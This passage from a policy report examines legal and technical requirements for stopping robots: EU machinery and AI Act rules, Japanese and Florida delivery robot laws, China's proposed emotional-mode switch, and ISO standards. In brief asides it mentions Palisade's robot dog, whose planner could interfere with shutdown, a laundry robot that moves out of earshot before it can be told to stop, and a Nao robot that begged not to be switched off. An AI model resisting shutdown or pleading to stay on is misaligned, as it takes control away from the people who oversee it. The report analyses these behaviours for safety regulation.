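"Missing technology" can also mean missing collision avoidance rather than a missing stop control. In one of the incidents, from 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, leaving the child scraped and bruised, and continued its patrol once the way was clear. Perez counts this as a case without a stop, but he identifies the missing technology as the ability to detect the hazard in time. A stop button would have done little for the child unless someone had seen the collision coming.

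Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez settled disputed cases about physical harm and autonomous systems himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, so the count of 51 to 13 is less reliable than it looks.

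The records also leave out most cases in which a stop control worked, because a robot that halts when a shopper presses its button harms nobody and seldom makes the news. The 80 per cent figure covers only reported incidents and does not measure how often stop controls fail.

Perez then looked for duties to stop AI systems in forty legal texts, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding duties, and only three of the seven apply them to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean act and Vietnam's AI law. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger, unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no office exists to use it. Vietnam's law requires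 developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets agencies demand the same.

The count understates how many laws apply to robots, because Perez deliberately left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It also doesn't include the EU's machinery law, whose rules on stopping machines are much more detailed than anything in the AI Act.

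### The EU's rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers assemblies of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part, a definition that fits robots. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Three of the machine design requirements in its Annex III deal directly with stopping.

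Section 1.2.4.3 requires an emergency stop on most machines. People must be able to see the control clearly and reach it quickly, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The rules for holding and releasing the stop match those in ISO 13850. The section exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The second exemption probably doesn't cover a humanoid that topples when it loses power, because the section also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, which would include crouching before the power is cut.

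Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. A robot whose planner could interfere with shutdown after a person pressed the button, as Palisade's robot dog did, would presumably fail this requirement. The laundry robot that carries its basket out of earshot before its owner speaks would not fail it, because nobody has given a command yet.

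The same section has rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour, a phrase aimed at machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, which the maker could define as the whole house. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. This requirement is the closest the regulation comes to corrigibility, but it is a duty on the maker, and the regulation doesn't explain how to test a planner for corrigibility.

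Section 3.2.4 requires mobile machines that work without a permanent operator to have, where relevant, a supervisory function. This function sends information to a person elsewhere and lets that person stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but do nothing else. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or by camera. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. In effect, the law requires a heartbeat, a regular signal confirming that the supervisory link works, and a delivery robot that has lost its supervisor may not carry on as before.

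### Why a home robot may fall outside them

The regulation doesn't apply to appliances for home use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is such an appliance. Those directives require products to be safe but, unlike the regulation, have no section on emergency stops.

The exclusion of household appliances from the machinery rules hardly matters for a vacuum, since its owner can pick it up. A home humanoid is harder to classify. 1X sells NEO for chores in the home, so a maker could argue that such a robot is a household appliance, like a dishwasher. If regulators accepted that, a 30 kg machine that walks among children would be exempt from the stop rules that apply to a robotic linen cart in a hospital, where the staff have training. The exclusion makes sense for appliances that stand still, but it would be odd to apply it to a humanoid.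 A maker could avoid the question by following the machinery rules anyway.

Exhibitors at trade fairs may also show a machine that breaks the rules, as long as a visible sign says so. During demonstrations they must still take adequate measures to protect people. If the humanoid that thrashed about on its stand in Beijing had done so at a European fair, the missing or unreachable stop control might have been lawful, but leaving staff to physically restrain the robot probably would not have counted as an adequate measure.

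### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Under a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, these systems should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Of the texts covered here, this phrase comes closest to addressing whether a robot can ignore its controls. The provider must build in the means to stop the system, and an organization that uses the system must suspend it if it becomes dangerous, but Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button.

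Authorities can instead act on the product by ordering the company responsible to withdraw or recall it. A recall under the Machinery Regulation aims to get the product back, but under the AI Act it can mean disabling the system where it is. An authority could therefore order a maker to remotely disable thousands of connected robots, as happened to Narayanan's vacuum, but with a legal reason and a procedure. The order should specify how the robots stop, because some will be on stairs, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

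None of this applies to robots yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope so that makers wouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover Article 14 of the AI Act, so a stop-button requirement should return in some form. EUROGIP cautions that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

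| Robot | Emergency stop under the machinery rules | Stop requirement from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | No, because it is a household appliance | Unlikely, because makers can usually assess such products themselves |
| Home humanoid | Unclear | Depends on which product law covers it |
| Hospital linen cart | Yes | By August 2028, through the machinery rules, if its AI counts as high-risk |

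For products, the high-risk rules apply only if an outside body must assess the product before sale and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended definition of a safety component, which covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and parts whose failure endangers them. A camera system that detects people is clearly included. A planner that might put a hot iron down on a sofa could be included under the second half of the definition.

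Under the machinery rules, a machine needs an outside assessment if machine learning performs a safety function. A cart with a learned planner and a simple, separate safety controller may therefore avoid that assessment and, as a result, the AI rules on stopping. That seems acceptable, because the ordinary emergency-stop rules still apply to the cart, and a stop that doesn't depend on AI is better.

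Families have no duties under the AI Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A hospital must suspend a dangerous high-risk system, but a parent who leaves a robot on after it knocks over furniture does not break the Act. In homes, the law therefore has to rely almost entirely on what the maker builds into the robot.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pedestrians share the pavement with delivery robots they didn't buy and whose manuals they haven't read. Japan's Road Traffic Act has had a category for these robots since April 2023. They may travel at up to 6 km/h and follow the rules for pedestrians, and their operators must notify the local authorities before using them. The legal definition includes an emergency stop device, so a robot without one falls outside the category.

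Florida relies more on the operator. Its statute on personal delivery devices requires brakes that bring the robot to a controlled stop and an operator who actively controls or monitors it. The robot must also carry a plate with a unique number and the operator's contact details. The statute does not require a stop button for passers-by.

The plate is useful for a complaint the next day, but a woman whose walking frame is caught on the robot would have to read the number, dial and wait for an answer, which could easily take a minute. The operator may notice sooner if she is watching that robot and not one of her others. A button on the casing would halt the robot at once, and this benefit seems to outweigh the nuisance of an occasional prank.

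### China's switch for emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in home care and childcare. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robots would need a one-touch control for their "emotional mode". They would also have to say that they are robots, ask users to agree before intimate contact, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

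The switch turns off the robot's emotional mode but leaves its motors running, so it isn't a stop control. It could still make a stop control more effective. Nearly a third of the people whose Nao robot begged to stay on left it on, and a robot with its emotional mode off presumably wouldn't beg. But this helps only if someone has used the switch beforehand, because a person whose hand is caught in a robot's elbow won't think to change its mode first. A rule against such pleas in any mode would protect people better.

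Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever is responsible. Florida's plate for delivery robots serves a similar purpose.

The ethics standard is one of nine that the ministry plans for humanoids. The others include standards for electrical and mechanical safety, which would probably contain any requirements for an emergency stop. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their machines can do, but they also benefit from rules that their current products already meet. The public had one week to comment, from 3 to 9 December.

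### Standards for service robots and for robots that balance

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation specify what a machine must achieve and mostly leave the details to standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognized one, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most makers prefer this to proving compliance another way.

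The main standard for service robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the second edition will extend to service robots in personal and commercial use. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval, the last step before publication, and the 2014 edition was still current.

In May 2026 an article in IEEE Spectrum criticized the revision for lacking test methods. That is a serious gap for stop controls. Suppose a maker claims that its robot stops within 0.7 m. One laboratory might confirm the figure with an empty robot on dry concrete, while another might use a polished floor and a full tray and measure twice that distance. Without an agreed method, both results are valid and a buyer can't compare two robots. A standard for everything from window cleaners to humanoids can hardly prescribe a single test, but it could at least require the maker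 to state the floor, the load and the speed.

Robots that have to balance need more than this, because stopping can itself be dangerous for them. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that stay upright only by active control. It is expected in 2028, about two years after the first deliveries 1X planned for NEO. It will cover industrial robots like Digit, which work in warehouses with trained staff. Makers of home humanoids can borrow from it, but until there is an equivalent for the home, each company decides whether its robot crouches, freezes or falls when a person presses the stop button.
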